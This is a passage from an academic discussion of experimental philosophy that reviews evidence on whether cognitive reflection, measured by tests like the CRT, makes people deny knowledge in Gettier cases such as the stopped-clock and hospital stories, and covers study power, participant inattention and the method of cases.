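| Correlation between REI score and knowledge denial | –0.12 (*p* = 0.12) | –0.09 (*p* = 0.16) |

Response time made practically no difference. The figure for the first experiment leaves out the delay group, who had to wait. Response time is a poor measure of reflection, though, because a slow answer may come from a slow or distracted reader.

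Both correlations with the REI are negative, though neither is significant. People who described themselves as analytical were, if anything, more likely to say that Wanda knew. In the control group of the second experiment, the correlation was –0.21 (*p* = 0.05). The average of the two correlations in the table, weighted by sample size, is about –0.10, which would just reach significance with 443 people (*p* ≈ 0.03). This calculation is rough, and a correlation of that size accounts for only about 1% of the variation in answers. But the result makes it unlikely that people who see themselves as analytical strongly tend to side with philosophers about the clock.

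The same team also found no effect of the four methods in three further experiments, on foreseen side effects, what names refer to, and whether knowledge requires belief.

### Do these methods make people reflect?

Kneer and colleagues don't report checking whether any of the methods made participants more reflective. They also don't report what people in the reasons group wrote, which could have shown who had noticed that the clock would have read three o'clock whatever the time was. In reply to the worry that their methods were too weak, they say that, together with earlier studies, there are now "eight different ways of inducing reflection", none of which supports the reflection defence. But the eight seem to include response times, the REI, the Need for Cognition scale and the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). These are meant to measure how people think and do nothing to change it, which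 would leave only four methods of inducing reflection.

Other psychologists have tested whether methods like these improve people's scores on trick puzzles. In an online experiment, 1,748 people in Britain answered four puzzles that need hardly any arithmetic. One asks what place you are in if you pass the person in second place in a race. The answer is second, but many people say first. The researchers compared people who received various kinds of encouragement with two control groups.

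Asking people to wait at least 20 seconds before each answer did not improve their scores. Neither did having them write about a time when careful reasoning had served them well. But people who had to justify each answer in at least a sentence scored between 0.40 and 0.47 standard deviations higher than the control groups. A short training session worked about equally well. People answered three trick questions, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark (none, because it was Noah's ark), and then saw the correct answers with explanations. Combining training with justification gave no clear further benefit.

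These results cast doubt on whether a delay makes people more reflective, but they are not conclusive. The waiting was voluntary, and about a third of the answers came before the 20 seconds were up, whereas Kneer and colleagues enforced their delay. Earlier evidence for the value of waiting is also weaker than it looks, because many experiments compare people who have to wait with people who have to hurry, and the hurrying may cause the difference.

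There is more direct evidence that giving reasons makes people reflect. The justification task in that evidence differed slightly from the one in the clock experiments, since people justified each answer as they gave it, but it is similar enough to make the reasons group the most informative of the four. In the second clock experiment, this group denied knowledge less often than the control group by about 10 points. The 95% confidence interval implied by the test statistic runs from roughly 25 points less denial to 4 points more. So a method that probably does make people reflect did not produce a large shift towards the philosophers' answer. A modest shift remains possible, because the difference in the first experiment was in the opposite direction.

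The puzzle method has had mixed results. In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012), Joseph Paxton, Lyle Ungar and Joshua Greene found that taking the CRT before judging moral dilemmas made people's answers more utilitarian, meaning that they were more willing to accept harm to someone for a better overall result. Other attempts to use the test this way have had unreliable effects, and it isn't obvious why it should work. Someone who writes "10 cents" for the price of the ball doesn't learn that the answer is wrong, so they have no reason to become more careful. In the training session, people did learn of their mistakes.

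Other methods have worked less well. Large studies have failed to replicate findings that people reason better after reading text in a hard-to-read font or looking at a picture of Rodin's *The Thinker*.

Even a method that makes people think may not improve their judgment. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested this on professional philosophers and other academics. They used moral dilemmas about runaway trolleys, in which saving several people means killing one, and problems that describe the same outcome as lives saved or as deaths. The order of the dilemmas and the wording of the problems influenced the philosophers' answers. Making people wait and encouraging them to consider other versions of the scenario did not reduce either effect. The effects were no smaller among participants who claimed expertise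 on these issues or said they already had a stable opinion about them. This is a harder test than an online survey, because the participants had both the training and the motivation to think the problems through, but it did not cover judgments about knowledge.

### What a failed experiment can rule out

Kneer and colleagues calculated that their first clock experiment had a better than 90% chance of detecting a moderate effect but a low chance of detecting a small one. To see what this means in percentage points, take two groups of 36, about the size of theirs, with around half of each group denying knowledge. The standard error of the difference between them is

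√(0.25/36 + 0.25/36) ≈ 0.118

or about 12 points. A difference has to be nearly twice its standard error to count as statistically significant, so a comparison between one method and the control group would need a gap of about 23 points.

No method of encouraging reflection is likely to produce a large change in how often people deny knowledge. In the 24-site survey, the odds ratios implied a gap in knowledge denial of about 17 percentage points between people who solved all three CRT puzzles and people who solved none. Even if reflection explained that entire gap, and worked the same way in the clock case as in the hospital case, each extra puzzle solved would go with a rise of only a little under 6 points. The better methods of encouraging reflection raise scores on trick puzzles by about half a standard deviation, which on the CRT is about half a puzzle. Multiplying the two gives an expected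 change of about 3 points. A study would need more than 4,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

This estimate is crude because it treats different puzzle tests as interchangeable and ignores the possibility that a method could work much better on stories than on puzzles. But it shows that the clock experiments are compatible with a causal effect as large as one would expect from the surveys. The experiments do count against the idea that quick lay answers would be quite different if people gave the story some more thought.

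Kneer and colleagues accept that they can't rule out small effects, but they argue that such effects wouldn't help the reflection defence, because lay people and philosophers often disagree by much more. This is a good reply to someone who hopes that reflection will close the gap, but it doesn't settle whether reflection makes people any more likely to deny knowledge.

The researchers may also have hidden an effect by excluding participants who failed the comprehension question. Waiting or giving reasons could help by making a careless reader notice that the clock is broken. If careless readers gave different answers, removing them from every group, including the control group, would make the control group look more like the groups encouraged to reflect. The exclusions help test whether reflection changes the minds of people who have understood the story, but they also mean that the experiment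 can't measure how much careful reading matters.

The clock experiments also had no matched story in which the clock was running. This would have mattered more if the methods had worked, because an increase in denial could have come from a general reluctance to say that anyone knows anything. That is a realistic possibility. In *The Effects of Reflective Reasoning on Philosophical Dilemmas*, Ervin and Corral (2022) gave people positions on philosophical topics such as mind-body dualism, the view that mind and body are distinct. People who first did a reflective thinking task were more sceptical of the positions than people who did not, although this depended on the topic. If reflection makes people harder to convince in general, fewer of them may agree that "Wanda knows what time it is", for reasons unrelated to luck.

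### Puzzles first or stories first

Byrd instead varied whether people took a reflection test before or after judging philosophical cases. He registered his plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. He recruited participants in the United States from a university and three online services (Mechanical Turk, CloudResearch and Prolific). They responded to ten thought experiments from epistemology, ethics and the philosophy of mind.

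Researchers can use this design to test for two effects at once. If taking the test makes people more reflective, those who take it first should answer the philosophical questions differently from those who take it last. If thinking about philosophy makes people more reflective, those who start with the philosophical questions should score higher on the test. Researchers can also check, as in an ordinary survey, whether people with higher scores give different answers.

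Byrd reports in the paper behind the Upon Reflection episode that people who scored higher on a reflection test were again more likely to deny that accidentally true beliefs count as knowledge. Taking the test first did not change people's philosophical answers, but those who answered the philosophical questions first did better on the test.

Byrd concludes that these and other data suggest causation can run in both directions between reflection and philosophy. His own experiment supports only the direction from philosophy to reflection. It isn't strong evidence against the other direction, because taking a reflection test may not have made anyone more reflective. People who get the puzzles wrong aren't corrected, and some participants may already know the puzzles. Woike (2019), in *Upon Repeated Reflection*, ran three studies with a total of 3,660 people and found that how long someone had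 been a Mechanical Turk worker influenced their answers to the bat-and-ball problem and to problems that merely resembled it. A worker who remembers the answer from an earlier survey gets a point without reconsidering anything. Oddly, Mechanical Turk workers were no more successful overall than members of a commercial panel with less exposure to the test. But a version of the test with different numbers correlated better with other measures of good reasoning, as one would expect if familiarity had made the original a worse measure.

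The improvement in test scores is the more surprising result. Byrd's design shows that answering the philosophical questions first raised the scores, but the philosophy may not have been the cause. Ten questions on any demanding subject might have prepared people for the test. Participants who dislike effort may also have quit before reaching the test, leaving a more reflective group to take it. A comparison group that answered ten equally demanding questions on another subject could separate these explanations, if the researchers also recorded who dropped out.

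This effect probably doesn't explain why reflection scores correlate with knowledge denial. A correlation depends on differences between people, and everyone in the group that answered the philosophical questions first had the same questions and so the same opportunity to benefit. The 24-site survey also gave everyone the philosophical stories before the CRT. The effect could produce a correlation there only if people who denied that Paul knew his wife was in hospital gained more from the stories than people who said he knew. This could happen if some participants engaged more deeply with every task, but then their engagement would be the main explanation for the correlation.

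In *Research*, an overview on his website, Byrd writes that newer "nudges and tricks" do not reliably make people more reflective, and that he and his collaborators get better results from thought experiments and Socratic dialogue, in which people question each other's reasoning. He also recommends recording what participants think as they work through a problem. In a Gettier study, a recording could show whether someone first thought "she knows" and then changed their mind, which researchers can't tell from response times and final answers.

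### Participants who don't pay attention

One of Byrd's four participant sources produced up to 18 times as many low-quality respondents as the other three. Inattentive participants can hide the effect of an experiment or create a correlation where none exists.

Researchers have documented the problem most fully on Mechanical Turk, where Kneer and colleagues recruited all their participants. Hauser, Moss and colleagues (2022) report in *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* that concern grew after a wave of suspected bots in 2018, and that older safeguards, such as accepting only workers with a 95% approval rating, no longer work. CloudResearch has assessed about 165,000 Mechanical Turk workers and blocked about 65,000 of them for poor-quality data. Several members of the team work for CloudResearch, which sells access to the workers it approves,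 so they have an interest in the conclusion.

*Failure to Comprehend Determinism or Failure to Measure Comprehension*, a study of judgments about free will, provides independent evidence for this. After reading the same story, 76% of Prolific participants passed one comprehension check, compared with 24% of Mechanical Turk participants. On another check, the figures were 80% and 23%. But about nine in ten people from both platforms failed two other checks, which suggests that failures sometimes result from badly designed questions as well as careless reading.

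Participants who ignore the story dilute the measured effect. If a method raises knowledge denial by 10 points among attentive people, and a quarter of the sample clicks at random, the average rise is only 7.5 points. Kneer and colleagues used attention and comprehension tests, which excluded a quarter of the participants in their first clock experiment but only 6% in the second, though someone who guesses can still pass such tests by luck.

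People who click at random can also create a correlation between CRT scores and denying knowledge, even if reflection has no effect. For example, a survey might include 200 attentive people and 100 who click at random. Half of the attentive people have high CRT scores, and 70% of each half deny knowledge. The random clickers all have low scores, because they rarely hit on the right answers, and half of them deny knowledge. In total, 70% of the 100 high scorers deny knowledge, compared with 60% of the 200 low scorers (70 attentive people and 50 random clickers), and this 10-point difference is due entirely to the random clickers.

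The same clickers would have the opposite effect with a story that fewer people see as a failure of knowledge. If only 30% of the attentive people denied knowledge, 30% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers would deny it. Random clicking could therefore make reflective people seem to agree with philosophers about the hospital story and disagree with them about the clock story. Byrd's correlation is less open to this objection than most, because he found it after removing low-quality participants.

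Combining participants from several sources adds a further complication, because average scores on the puzzles differ between sources. In *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, the average CRT score out of 3 was 2.20 on Prolific and 1.83 on Mechanical Turk, but only 1.39 on the survey platform Qualtrics and 1.11 on Pollfish, which reaches people through their phones. Mechanical Turk workers averaged 1.90 on a computer but 0.70 on a phone. If people on one platform also deny knowledge more often, for whatever reason, pooling the platforms will produce a link between scores and answers. Researchers can avoid this by comparing people only with others from the same source, as the 24-site survey did with its sites.

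## What reflection scores measure, and why the studies disagree

Even attentive people can earn the same score on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) in different ways. On its bat-and-ball problem, one person thinks of the wrong answer, 10 cents, then checks the sum and rejects it. Another sets up the equation straight away and never considers 10 cents. If high scorers are mainly people who are good with numbers, the link between CRT scores and denying knowledge in Gettier cases may have little to do with reflection.

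### Puzzles with and without a trap

The tempting wrong answer is supposed to set the CRT apart from an ordinary mathematics test. Erceg, Galić and Ružojčić (2020), in *A reflection on cognitive reflection*, tested this claim with 506 students at the University of Zagreb, who solved ten CRT-type puzzles. In one, tall athletes are three times as likely as short ones to win a medal, and the team has won 60 medals. How many did the short athletes win? The tempting answer is 20, but the correct one is 15. The students also took the four-question Berlin Numeracy Test, which has no deliberate traps. For one question, they had to work out how often, on average, a five-sided die would show an odd number in 50 throws (30 times).

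Students' scores on the CRT and the numeracy test correlated at 0.58, or an estimated 0.93 after correcting for the noise in short tests. If resisting a tempting answer were a separate skill, the correlation should have been lower, because some students would have done well on one test and badly on the other. A statistical model with one underlying trait fitted the answers about as well as a model with two. The students also judged logical arguments, a task designed to measure reflection without mathematics. Their scores on this task had a corrected correlation of only 0.66 with their CRT scores, so the CRT had more in common with the numeracy test than with another reflection test.

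The question about the die also has a tempting wrong answer, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Many people would say 25, reasoning that half of all numbers are odd. Erceg and colleagues also checked whether puzzles with more tempting wrong answers were better measures of the shared trait, and found no relationship (*r* = –0.08). But they had only ten puzzles, too few to rule out even a strong relationship.

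Erceg and colleagues think the CRT and the numeracy test both reward a habit of working carefully as well as mathematical ability. The logic problems need no mathematics, yet their correlations with other reasoning tasks nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for numeracy scores, so the numeracy test probably measured more than arithmetic. On this view, high scorers are careful from the start and don't necessarily catch themselves making a mistake. A careful reader of the hospital case could likewise notice at once that the patient is a stranger, and would have no first answer to reconsider.

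Other evidence suggests that the CRT measures something that intelligence tests miss. *Slower is not always better*, by Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues, discusses the best-known argument for this, which comes from a 2011 study by Toplak and colleagues. Toplak's team gave 346 students the CRT and 20 problems on which people often reason badly. Tests of intelligence and mental control, together with questionnaires about thinking habits, explained 25% of the variation in scores on the problems. The CRT explained another 11%. They concluded that people who score low on the CRT tend to be "cognitive misers", who avoid effortful thinking when an easy answer is available.

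The two results are compatible. Toplak's team measured vocabulary and visual reasoning but gave no dedicated numeracy test, so the extra 11% could come from the mix of numeracy and carefulness that Erceg and colleagues describe.

### Are wrong answers lazy answers?

If low scorers are cognitive misers, their wrong answers should be quick, and correct answers should take longer. Stupple and colleagues timed 391 students at two English universities on the three original puzzles. Students who took longer got more puzzles right, but the correlation was only 0.18. On the bat-and-ball problem, correct answers took longer than the tempting wrong one, as expected. There was no significant difference on the other two puzzles.

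People who gave the tempting answers typically took 19 to 25 seconds, which includes reading the question and typing but still leaves time for some thought. Of the 774 wrong answers, 127 were not the tempting ones. On the puzzles about machines and lily pads, these other wrong answers took longer than the tempting ones, which suggests that the students were trying hard and failing. Stupple and colleagues call such people "cognitive wastrels", and a low CRT score doesn't distinguish them from people who never tried.

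Levy (2022), in *What does the CRT measure?*, argues that the tempting but wrong answer to a CRT puzzle can be a reasonable one to give. People sensibly rely on what others tell them, including what others only imply. For example, if an employer's pension form comes with a contribution rate already filled in, a new employee may take that as a recommendation. Levy suggests that the wording of a CRT puzzle works as a similar but misleading hint, and that some low scorers are simply more inclined to follow hints.

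Levy cites an experiment that presented the puzzles as multiple-choice questions and left out the tempting answer. People still got 27% wrong. This shows that the puzzles are harder than they look, but it gives little support to the idea about hints, which also can't easily explain the 127 wrong answers that weren't hinted at. Still, if Levy is right about some people, the idea could extend to Gettier cases. Someone who readily takes things at face value might accept the 10-cent answer and also count the belief based on a stopped clock as knowledge, without being lazy in either case.

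Recordings of people thinking aloud are more informative than response times, and they favour the usual interpretation of reflection tests. Byrd, one of the researchers who made these recordings, reports in a review of the field that the best predictor of success on tests without mathematics was whether people stopped to reconsider their first response. Correct answers usually involved reconsidering or giving reasons for another answer, while tempting wrong answers usually didn't. The recordings don't show that the same holds for the original, mathematical puzzles. Levy points to evidence that some people think of the correct answer to a CRT puzzle first.

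A CRT score therefore probably reflects numeracy and carefulness as well as reconsideration. It is also unreliable. Stupple and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.47 for the three puzzles. This statistic estimates how consistently the items on a test measure the same thing, and 0.7 is a common minimum. Noise of this kind shrinks correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

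If knowledge denial had a correlation of 0.15 with whatever the CRT measures, researchers would observe a correlation of only about 0.10, which is 0.15 times the square root of 0.47.

### Tests without arithmetic, and questionnaires

Psychologists have written verbal reflection tests to avoid measuring numeracy. One item reads: "Ann's father has a total of five daughters: Lala, Lele, Lili, Lolo, and ____." The vowels suggest Lulu, but the fifth daughter is Ann. Another kind of item asks whether a believable conclusion follows from its premises. For example, if all flowers have petals and roses have petals, does it follow that roses are flowers? Many people say yes because the conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, since things other than flowers might have petals.

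These items require careful reading but no arithmetic. Someone who forgets the first word of the question about Ann will get it wrong, which is much like forgetting that the Mary Jones at University Hospital isn't Paul's wife. If people who score high on verbal tests deny knowledge more often, skill at arithmetic is unlikely to be the reason, but careful reading is still a good explanation.

The Need for Cognition scale (NFC) and the Rational-Experiential Inventory (REI) are questionnaires that require no arithmetic, but people may be poor judges of how they think. Levy reports that people who gave the tempting wrong answers on the CRT scored no higher on the part of the REI about hunches than people who gave other wrong answers. They should have scored higher if the tempting answers come from trusting hunches. In the Zagreb data, a questionnaire about open-minded thinking correlated at only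 0.22 with the CRT.

Stupple and colleagues nevertheless recommend using questionnaires alongside the puzzles, because they could help distinguish people who don't want to think hard from people who try and fail. That is a good reason to use both, but it doesn't make them interchangeable measures of reflection.

### What happens when researchers control for other traits

Byrd's 2022 study, *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike*, is the most thorough attempt to separate reflection from these other traits. Its second sample had 705 people, recruited mostly through philosophy blogs and a mailing list. About 280 had a doctorate in philosophy or were working towards one. Participants gave their views on 19 philosophical questions, then took a new reflection test with 14 items, most of them non-mathematical.

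None of the 19 questions concerned a Gettier case. The closest were about what makes a belief justified and whether knowledge depends more on experience or on reason. Reflection scores correlated slightly with answers to the first (0.09) and not detectably with answers to the second (0.03). The study therefore can't show whether the link between reflection and knowledge denial would remain after the same controls, though it does show how those controls can affect similar links.

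Eight of the views correlated with reflection at a strict significance threshold. Only three of these correlations remained significant after Byrd controlled for philosophical training, numeracy, logical skill, open-minded thinking, personality, age and gender. More reflective people were less likely to believe in God, and more likely to think that science describes the fundamental nature of the world and that using a name like "Santa Claus" doesn't imply that its bearer exists.

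However, the five links that lost significance did not all disappear. Byrd's regression included two reflection scores, the number of correct answers and the number of tempting wrong ones. On average, people gave 9.8 correct answers and 3.9 tempting wrong ones out of 14, so people who scored higher on one tended to score lower on the other. Neither score can add much to what the other predicts, so both may fall short of significance even if reflection matters.

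As a rough remedy, the last column below combines the two weights. It estimates how many standard deviations a view shifts for someone who is one standard deviation above average on correct answers and one below average on tempting ones.

| View | Correlation with correct answers | Combined weight after controls |
|---|---|---|
| God exists | –0.35 | –0.18 |
| The mind is entirely physical | 0.29 | 0.20 |
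| Politics should be egalitarian, not libertarian | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Science describes the fundamental nature of the world | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| The contents of the mind depend on the outside world | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| In the trolley problem, one should turn the trolley | 0.19 | –0.03 |
| A name can be used without implying that its bearer exists | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Personal identity is psychological, not physical | 0.17 | –0.01 |

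For three views, including the one about the trolley, little of the link remains. But the links with physicalism and egalitarian politics seem largely intact, although Byrd did not find them significant and we can't tell from the published weights whether the combined figures are. So "most links disappeared" slightly overstates the case for confounding, where some other trait produces the correlation by affecting both the score and the view.

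Statistical controls can also remove some of the effect of reflection itself. The open-mindedness questionnaire measures whether people agree that beliefs should change in response to new evidence. Someone who acts on that principle is arguably being reflective, so controlling for open-mindedness may remove part of what the study was meant to measure. And if reflective people are drawn to philosophy, and philosophy changes their views, controlling for a doctorate hides a real but indirect effect of reflection.

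The trolley result is the more worrying precedent for Gettier cases because it also concerns a judgment about a particular story. The 24-site survey lacked several of Byrd's controls, and nobody can infer from the table whether the survey's result is more like the trolley result or the result about God.

### Four ways to get the same correlation

High scorers could deny knowledge more often for at least four reasons, each with a different consequence that researchers could look for.

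| Possible cause of the link | What researchers should then find |
|---|---|
| Reflection changes people's answers | Making people reflect raises knowledge denial, and does so more in Gettier cases than in ordinary ones |
| Ability or careful reading affects both | The link disappears among people who are equally able and have noticed the same details |
| Exposure to philosophy affects both | The link disappears among people who have never studied such cases |
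| Thinking about philosophy raises test scores | People score higher after judging the cases, especially if they denied knowledge |

Ability could explain the correlation between CRT scores and answers even if it were only weakly related to the answers. If CRT scores are related to answers only through some other trait, the correlation between them is the trait's correlation with CRT scores multiplied by its correlation with answers. The Zagreb students' CRT and numeracy scores correlated at 0.58. If numeracy, or the carefulness that goes with it, correlated at just 0.17 with knowledge denial, CRT scores would correlate with knowledge denial at 0.58 × 0.17, or about 0.10, even if reflection had no effect.

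Adding a numeracy test to the survey would help, but it wouldn't settle the matter, because that test is noisy too. Suppose that a single trait affects knowledge denial, at a correlation of 0.15, and that the CRT and the numeracy test are both imperfect measures of it. Take 0.47 as the reliability of the CRT and 0.61, the Zagreb estimate, as that of the numeracy test. The two tests then correlate at √0.47 × √0.61, or about 0.54. Knowledge denial has a correlation of 0.103 with the CRT and 0.117 with the numeracy test. With both in a regression, the weight on the CRT is

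(0.103 – 0.54 × 0.117) / (1 – 0.54²) ≈ 0.056

More than half of the original 0.103 remains after controlling for numeracy, even though, by assumption, the CRT measures nothing that the numeracy test doesn't. In a large enough survey, that remainder would be statistically significant and would look like an effect of reflection. Erceg and colleagues raise this objection to earlier claims that the CRT predicts outcomes even after accounting for numeracy.

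Careful reading is also hard to distinguish from reflection. Someone may notice that the patient is a stranger because they read the story properly the first time, or because they reflected, doubting their first answer and going back to the story. To separate the two, we need to know when people noticed, and recordings of them thinking aloud would help show that.

Some evidence suggests that philosophical training and reflection go together for reasons other than a taste for puzzles. Among Byrd's participants with graduate training in philosophy, those who had studied it longer scored higher on the new reflection test. But the 24-site survey probably included too few philosophers for training to explain its result. Judging philosophical cases first raised reflection scores in Byrd's experiment, but nobody has shown that the effect is larger for people who deny knowledge in Gettier cases.

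This leaves reflection and careful reading as the most plausible explanations. Delays, payments and requests for reasons did not make people more likely to deny knowledge. This is only slight evidence for careful reading, because those methods may not have made people much more reflective.

### Why some studies find the link and others don't

Kneer and colleagues found no reliable link between REI scores and answers to the clock case, but Machery and colleagues found a clear link between CRT scores and answers to the hospital case. The two studies differed in measure, story, sample size and participants, and any of these might explain the disagreement.

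The measure has the best evidence behind it. In the 24-site survey, the same people judged the same story and took both kinds of test, and the CRT predicted their answers much better than the NFC did. Neither the story nor the sample can explain that. A rough calculation shows why questionnaires might fail even if reflection matters. The survey's odds ratios implied a gap of about 17 percentage points between CRT scores of 0 and 3, or 5.7 points for each puzzle. With a standard deviation of 1.2 puzzles, which is typical of online workers, and answers split about evenly, this amounts to a correlation of

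0.057 × 1.2 / 0.5 ≈ 0.14

If a questionnaire correlates at 0.22 with the CRT, as in Zagreb, and relates to knowledge denial only through what it shares with the CRT, its correlation with knowledge denial would be 0.22 × 0.14, or about 0.03, which is too small for almost any study to detect.

This explanation gives little support to the view that reflection produces the philosophers' answer. The puzzles also measure numeracy and careful reading, which the questionnaires don't, and we would expect the gap between the measures if those skills produced the answer instead. The gap could also mean that people don't know how reflective they are.

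It is less clear whether the story matters. If the link appeared only in the hospital case, it might just reflect careful readers reacting to Paul's mistake about the hospital. Byrd uses the broken clock to introduce the 2025 experiment and says that people who do better on reflection tests tend to give the orthodox answer to "this kind of thought experiment", but the clock is an illustration and participants may not have judged that exact story. If they did, the clock case isn't the reason Kneer and colleagues found no link. Either way, finding the link in a second dataset makes it less likely that the link depends on a quirk of Paul's story, though a direct comparison would be better.

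Small samples can certainly hide a link of this size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation *r* at the usual 5% threshold, a study needs roughly

*n* ≈ (2.8 / *r*)²

participants, where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. A correlation of 0.1 requires about 784 people. (Byrd's software gave 782.) A correlation of 0.03 requires about 8,700. The clock experiments had 179 and 264 participants, which gave them chances of about 27% and 37% of detecting a correlation of 0.1. The 24-site survey, with 2,230, was almost certain to detect it.

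But sample size can't be the whole explanation, because the correlations in both clock experiments were negative. The 95% confidence interval for their average runs from roughly –0.19 to –0.01, which excludes both 0.1 and the 0.03 expected of a questionnaire. Either chance played an unusually large part, or people who describe themselves as analytical really are slightly more willing to say that Wanda knows the time. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that they pride themselves on following the evidence, and the clock did show the right time.

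Inattentive participants could make the CRT predict knowledge denial when the NFC doesn't, whatever the effect of reflection. They tend to get low CRT scores, so in a case where most attentive people deny knowledge, low scores can go with fewer denials. But they needn't score low on the NFC, because careless people often tick the same option all the way down a questionnaire. If it contains equal numbers of statements for and against effortful thinking, ticking "agree" throughout gives a score in the middle.

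Random answers from inattentive respondents could explain the link between CRT scores and answers to the second question in the 24-site survey, on which large majorities denied that Paul knew. But the CRT also predicted answers to the plain question, which were much more evenly divided, so random answers would hardly have created a link there. Byrd also found the link in Upon Reflection after removing low-quality respondents. Inattention may therefore have inflated some of the figures, but it probably didn't create the link.

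### A study that could separate the explanations

A better study would measure people's traits about a week before they read any stories, so that neither task could affect the other. Participants would take a verbal reflection test, a matched set of puzzles without tempting answers, tests of numeracy and reading comprehension, and the NFC. They would also say whether they had studied philosophy or read similar stories before. If only the puzzles with tempting answers predicted whether people denied knowledge, ability would be a poor explanation.

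In the second session, each person would read one of four stories: the hospital case, the clock case, or an ordinary version of one of them, in which the patient is Paul's wife or the clock is running. The ordinary versions would show whether high scorers are simply reluctant to say that anyone knows anything. After answering, participants would say who the patient was or what the clock would have shown an hour later. The main analysis should include everyone, and a second should leave out people who got this wrong. If the link between reflection scores and answers existed only because low scorers had missed the detail, it would disappear in the second analysis.

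Half of the participants, chosen at random, would first do the short training with trick questions. The rest would spend the same time on an unrelated task. A smaller group would think aloud so the researchers could tell when people noticed the crucial detail.

The study would need about 1,570 people in each group to tell a correlation of 0.1 in a Gettier case from one of zero in its ordinary version, about twice as many as it would need to detect the 0.1 alone. With four stories, it would need about 6,300 people in total. Half of them would read a Gettier case, with about 1,570 of those trained and 1,570 not. The study would then have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 5 percentage points, due to the training, in the share of people who deny knowledge. Existing methods might produce a rise of only 3 points, so the researchers would need either more people or better training.

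## What the judgments show about the concept of knowledge

Suppose a study found that training in reflection makes people more likely to deny knowledge in Gettier cases. Philosophers could disagree about whether the trained participants had corrected a mistake about knowledge or had only picked up a stricter way of using the word "know". More data of the same kind wouldn't settle this, because the philosophers disagree about what we can learn about knowledge from people's answers to a story.

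### The method of cases

Philosophers who use the method of cases describe a situation, judge what is true in it, and reject any theory that implies otherwise. Hawke and Schoonen (2020), in *Are Gettier cases disturbing?*, spell out the reasoning with a reconstruction that they take from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. For the hospital case it goes roughly like this:

1. The events in the story could happen.
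2. If they did, someone would have a justified true belief without having knowledge.
3. So it is possible to have a justified true belief without having knowledge.
4. So knowledge is not simply justified true belief.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step, and the last two follow from the others. The surveys are relevant to the second step. Philosophers have mostly accepted it because they judge, on reading the story, that Paul doesn't know his wife is in hospital.

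The conclusion is about knowledge, not the word "know". Ludwig (2007), in *The Epistemology of Thought Experiments*, stresses that the question is what is true in the situation, not what we would say about it. He thinks we can answer because we have mastered the concept of knowledge, a skill people can have without being able to define knowledge. Williamson relies instead on the everyday ability to tell who knows what, and accepts that it sometimes fails. So if a reader who fully grasps the concept gives a wrong answer about Paul, Ludwig has to find a slip or misunderstanding that explains it, while Williamson can treat it as an ordinary mistake.

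### The experimentalist challenge

Some experimental philosophers have challenged the use of intuitions as evidence for or against philosophical theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy* reports. Their argument has two premises:

1. People's judgments about cases vary with irrelevant factors, such as the order of the stories, the wording or the reader's culture.
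2. Judgments that vary with irrelevant factors are poor evidence for theories.
3. So people's judgments about cases are poor evidence for theories.

The most serious objection to distrusting these judgments because order affects them is that the same reasoning would discredit nearly everything else people believe. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, point out that order also affects perception, memory, testimony and deliberate reasoning. They add that people sometimes learn something from the first case and apply it to the second, which they call an "updating effect", and that this alone is no reason to think the second judgment unreliable. A person who has just read about Emma's fake diamond might be more alert to the fact that knowledge requires truth, even if this then makes them too generous about the stopped clock.

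This objection works well against order effects but less well against the others. Growing up in one country rather than another doesn't teach people anything about whether Bob knows that Jill drives an American car.

The first premise has also lost much of its early support. Researchers have mostly failed to replicate both the cultural difference reported from Rutgers and the order effect in the Truetemp case, which is about a man with an unexplained ability to tell the temperature. In later experiments with far more participants, reading about a clear case of knowledge first made little or no difference to whether people said he knew the temperature. In one of those experiments, people were noticeably more willing to say he knew it after reading about someone who plainly didn't know something, but the others did not find this effect.

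Some variation will certainly remain, so the argument also needs a standard for how much is too much. Edouard Machery proposed one in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), which recommends suspending judgment about the standard philosophical cases, including Gettier cases. Hawke and Schoonen explain the standard with an example about climate change. If a population is half liberal and half conservative, and all the liberals say that global warming is real while all the conservatives say it isn't, the population as a whole is no more reliable than a coin toss. But if 80% of the conservatives agree with the liberals, 90% of people give the same answer, and the gap between the groups hardly matters. The standard depends on the average across the groups or versions of a case.

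Hawke and Schoonen apply Machery's standard to the hospital and clock cases. They use the question that offered "feels like he knows" as an alternative, on which 85% denied knowledge in the hospital case and 63% in the clock case. The average is 74%, which they reasonably describe as notable agreement. On the plain question in the same study, 76% and 35% denied knowledge, for an average of 56%, which is not far from an even split. The 41-point gap between the two cases is also above the 30 points that Machery counts as large. Whether these cases fail his standard therefore depends on which question one trusts.

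They also reply that the two stories differ in more than their details. Paul's source, a hospital receptionist, is normally reliable but misleads him once, while the stopped clock is an unreliable source that happens to be right once. Perhaps readers are responding to this difference, which could matter. But philosophers deny knowledge in both cases, so on the usual view the difference doesn't matter. Defending lay judgments as sensible in this way therefore makes it harder to say that lay people agree with philosophers.

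The experimentalist challenge would be much stronger if trivial changes to a story, such as new names or a different setting, led most people to deny knowledge where most had attributed it, but little of the challenge would remain if those changes shifted the results by only a few percentage points.

### Knobe against Stich and Machery

Experimental philosophers disagree about how stable these judgments are. Joshua Knobe argued in 2019 that they are surprisingly stable across demographic groups, because researchers kept finding an unexpected pattern in one group and then finding it again in others. Stich and Machery replied that this picture of the field was misleading and pointed to many studies that had found demographic differences. Knobe answered that even in those studies the patterns were much the same. Two groups might differ in how often they gave an answer, but the same change to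 a story tended to shift both groups' answers in the same direction.

The Gettier surveys contain some evidence for both sides. In Brazil, India, Japan and the United States, more people denied knowledge in the hospital case than in the clock case, and more denied it on the second question than on the first. This is the kind of stability Knobe has in mind. But the surveys also found the kind of difference Stich and Machery describe, since 85% of the Brazilians denied that Paul knew on the plain question, compared with 36% of the Indians.

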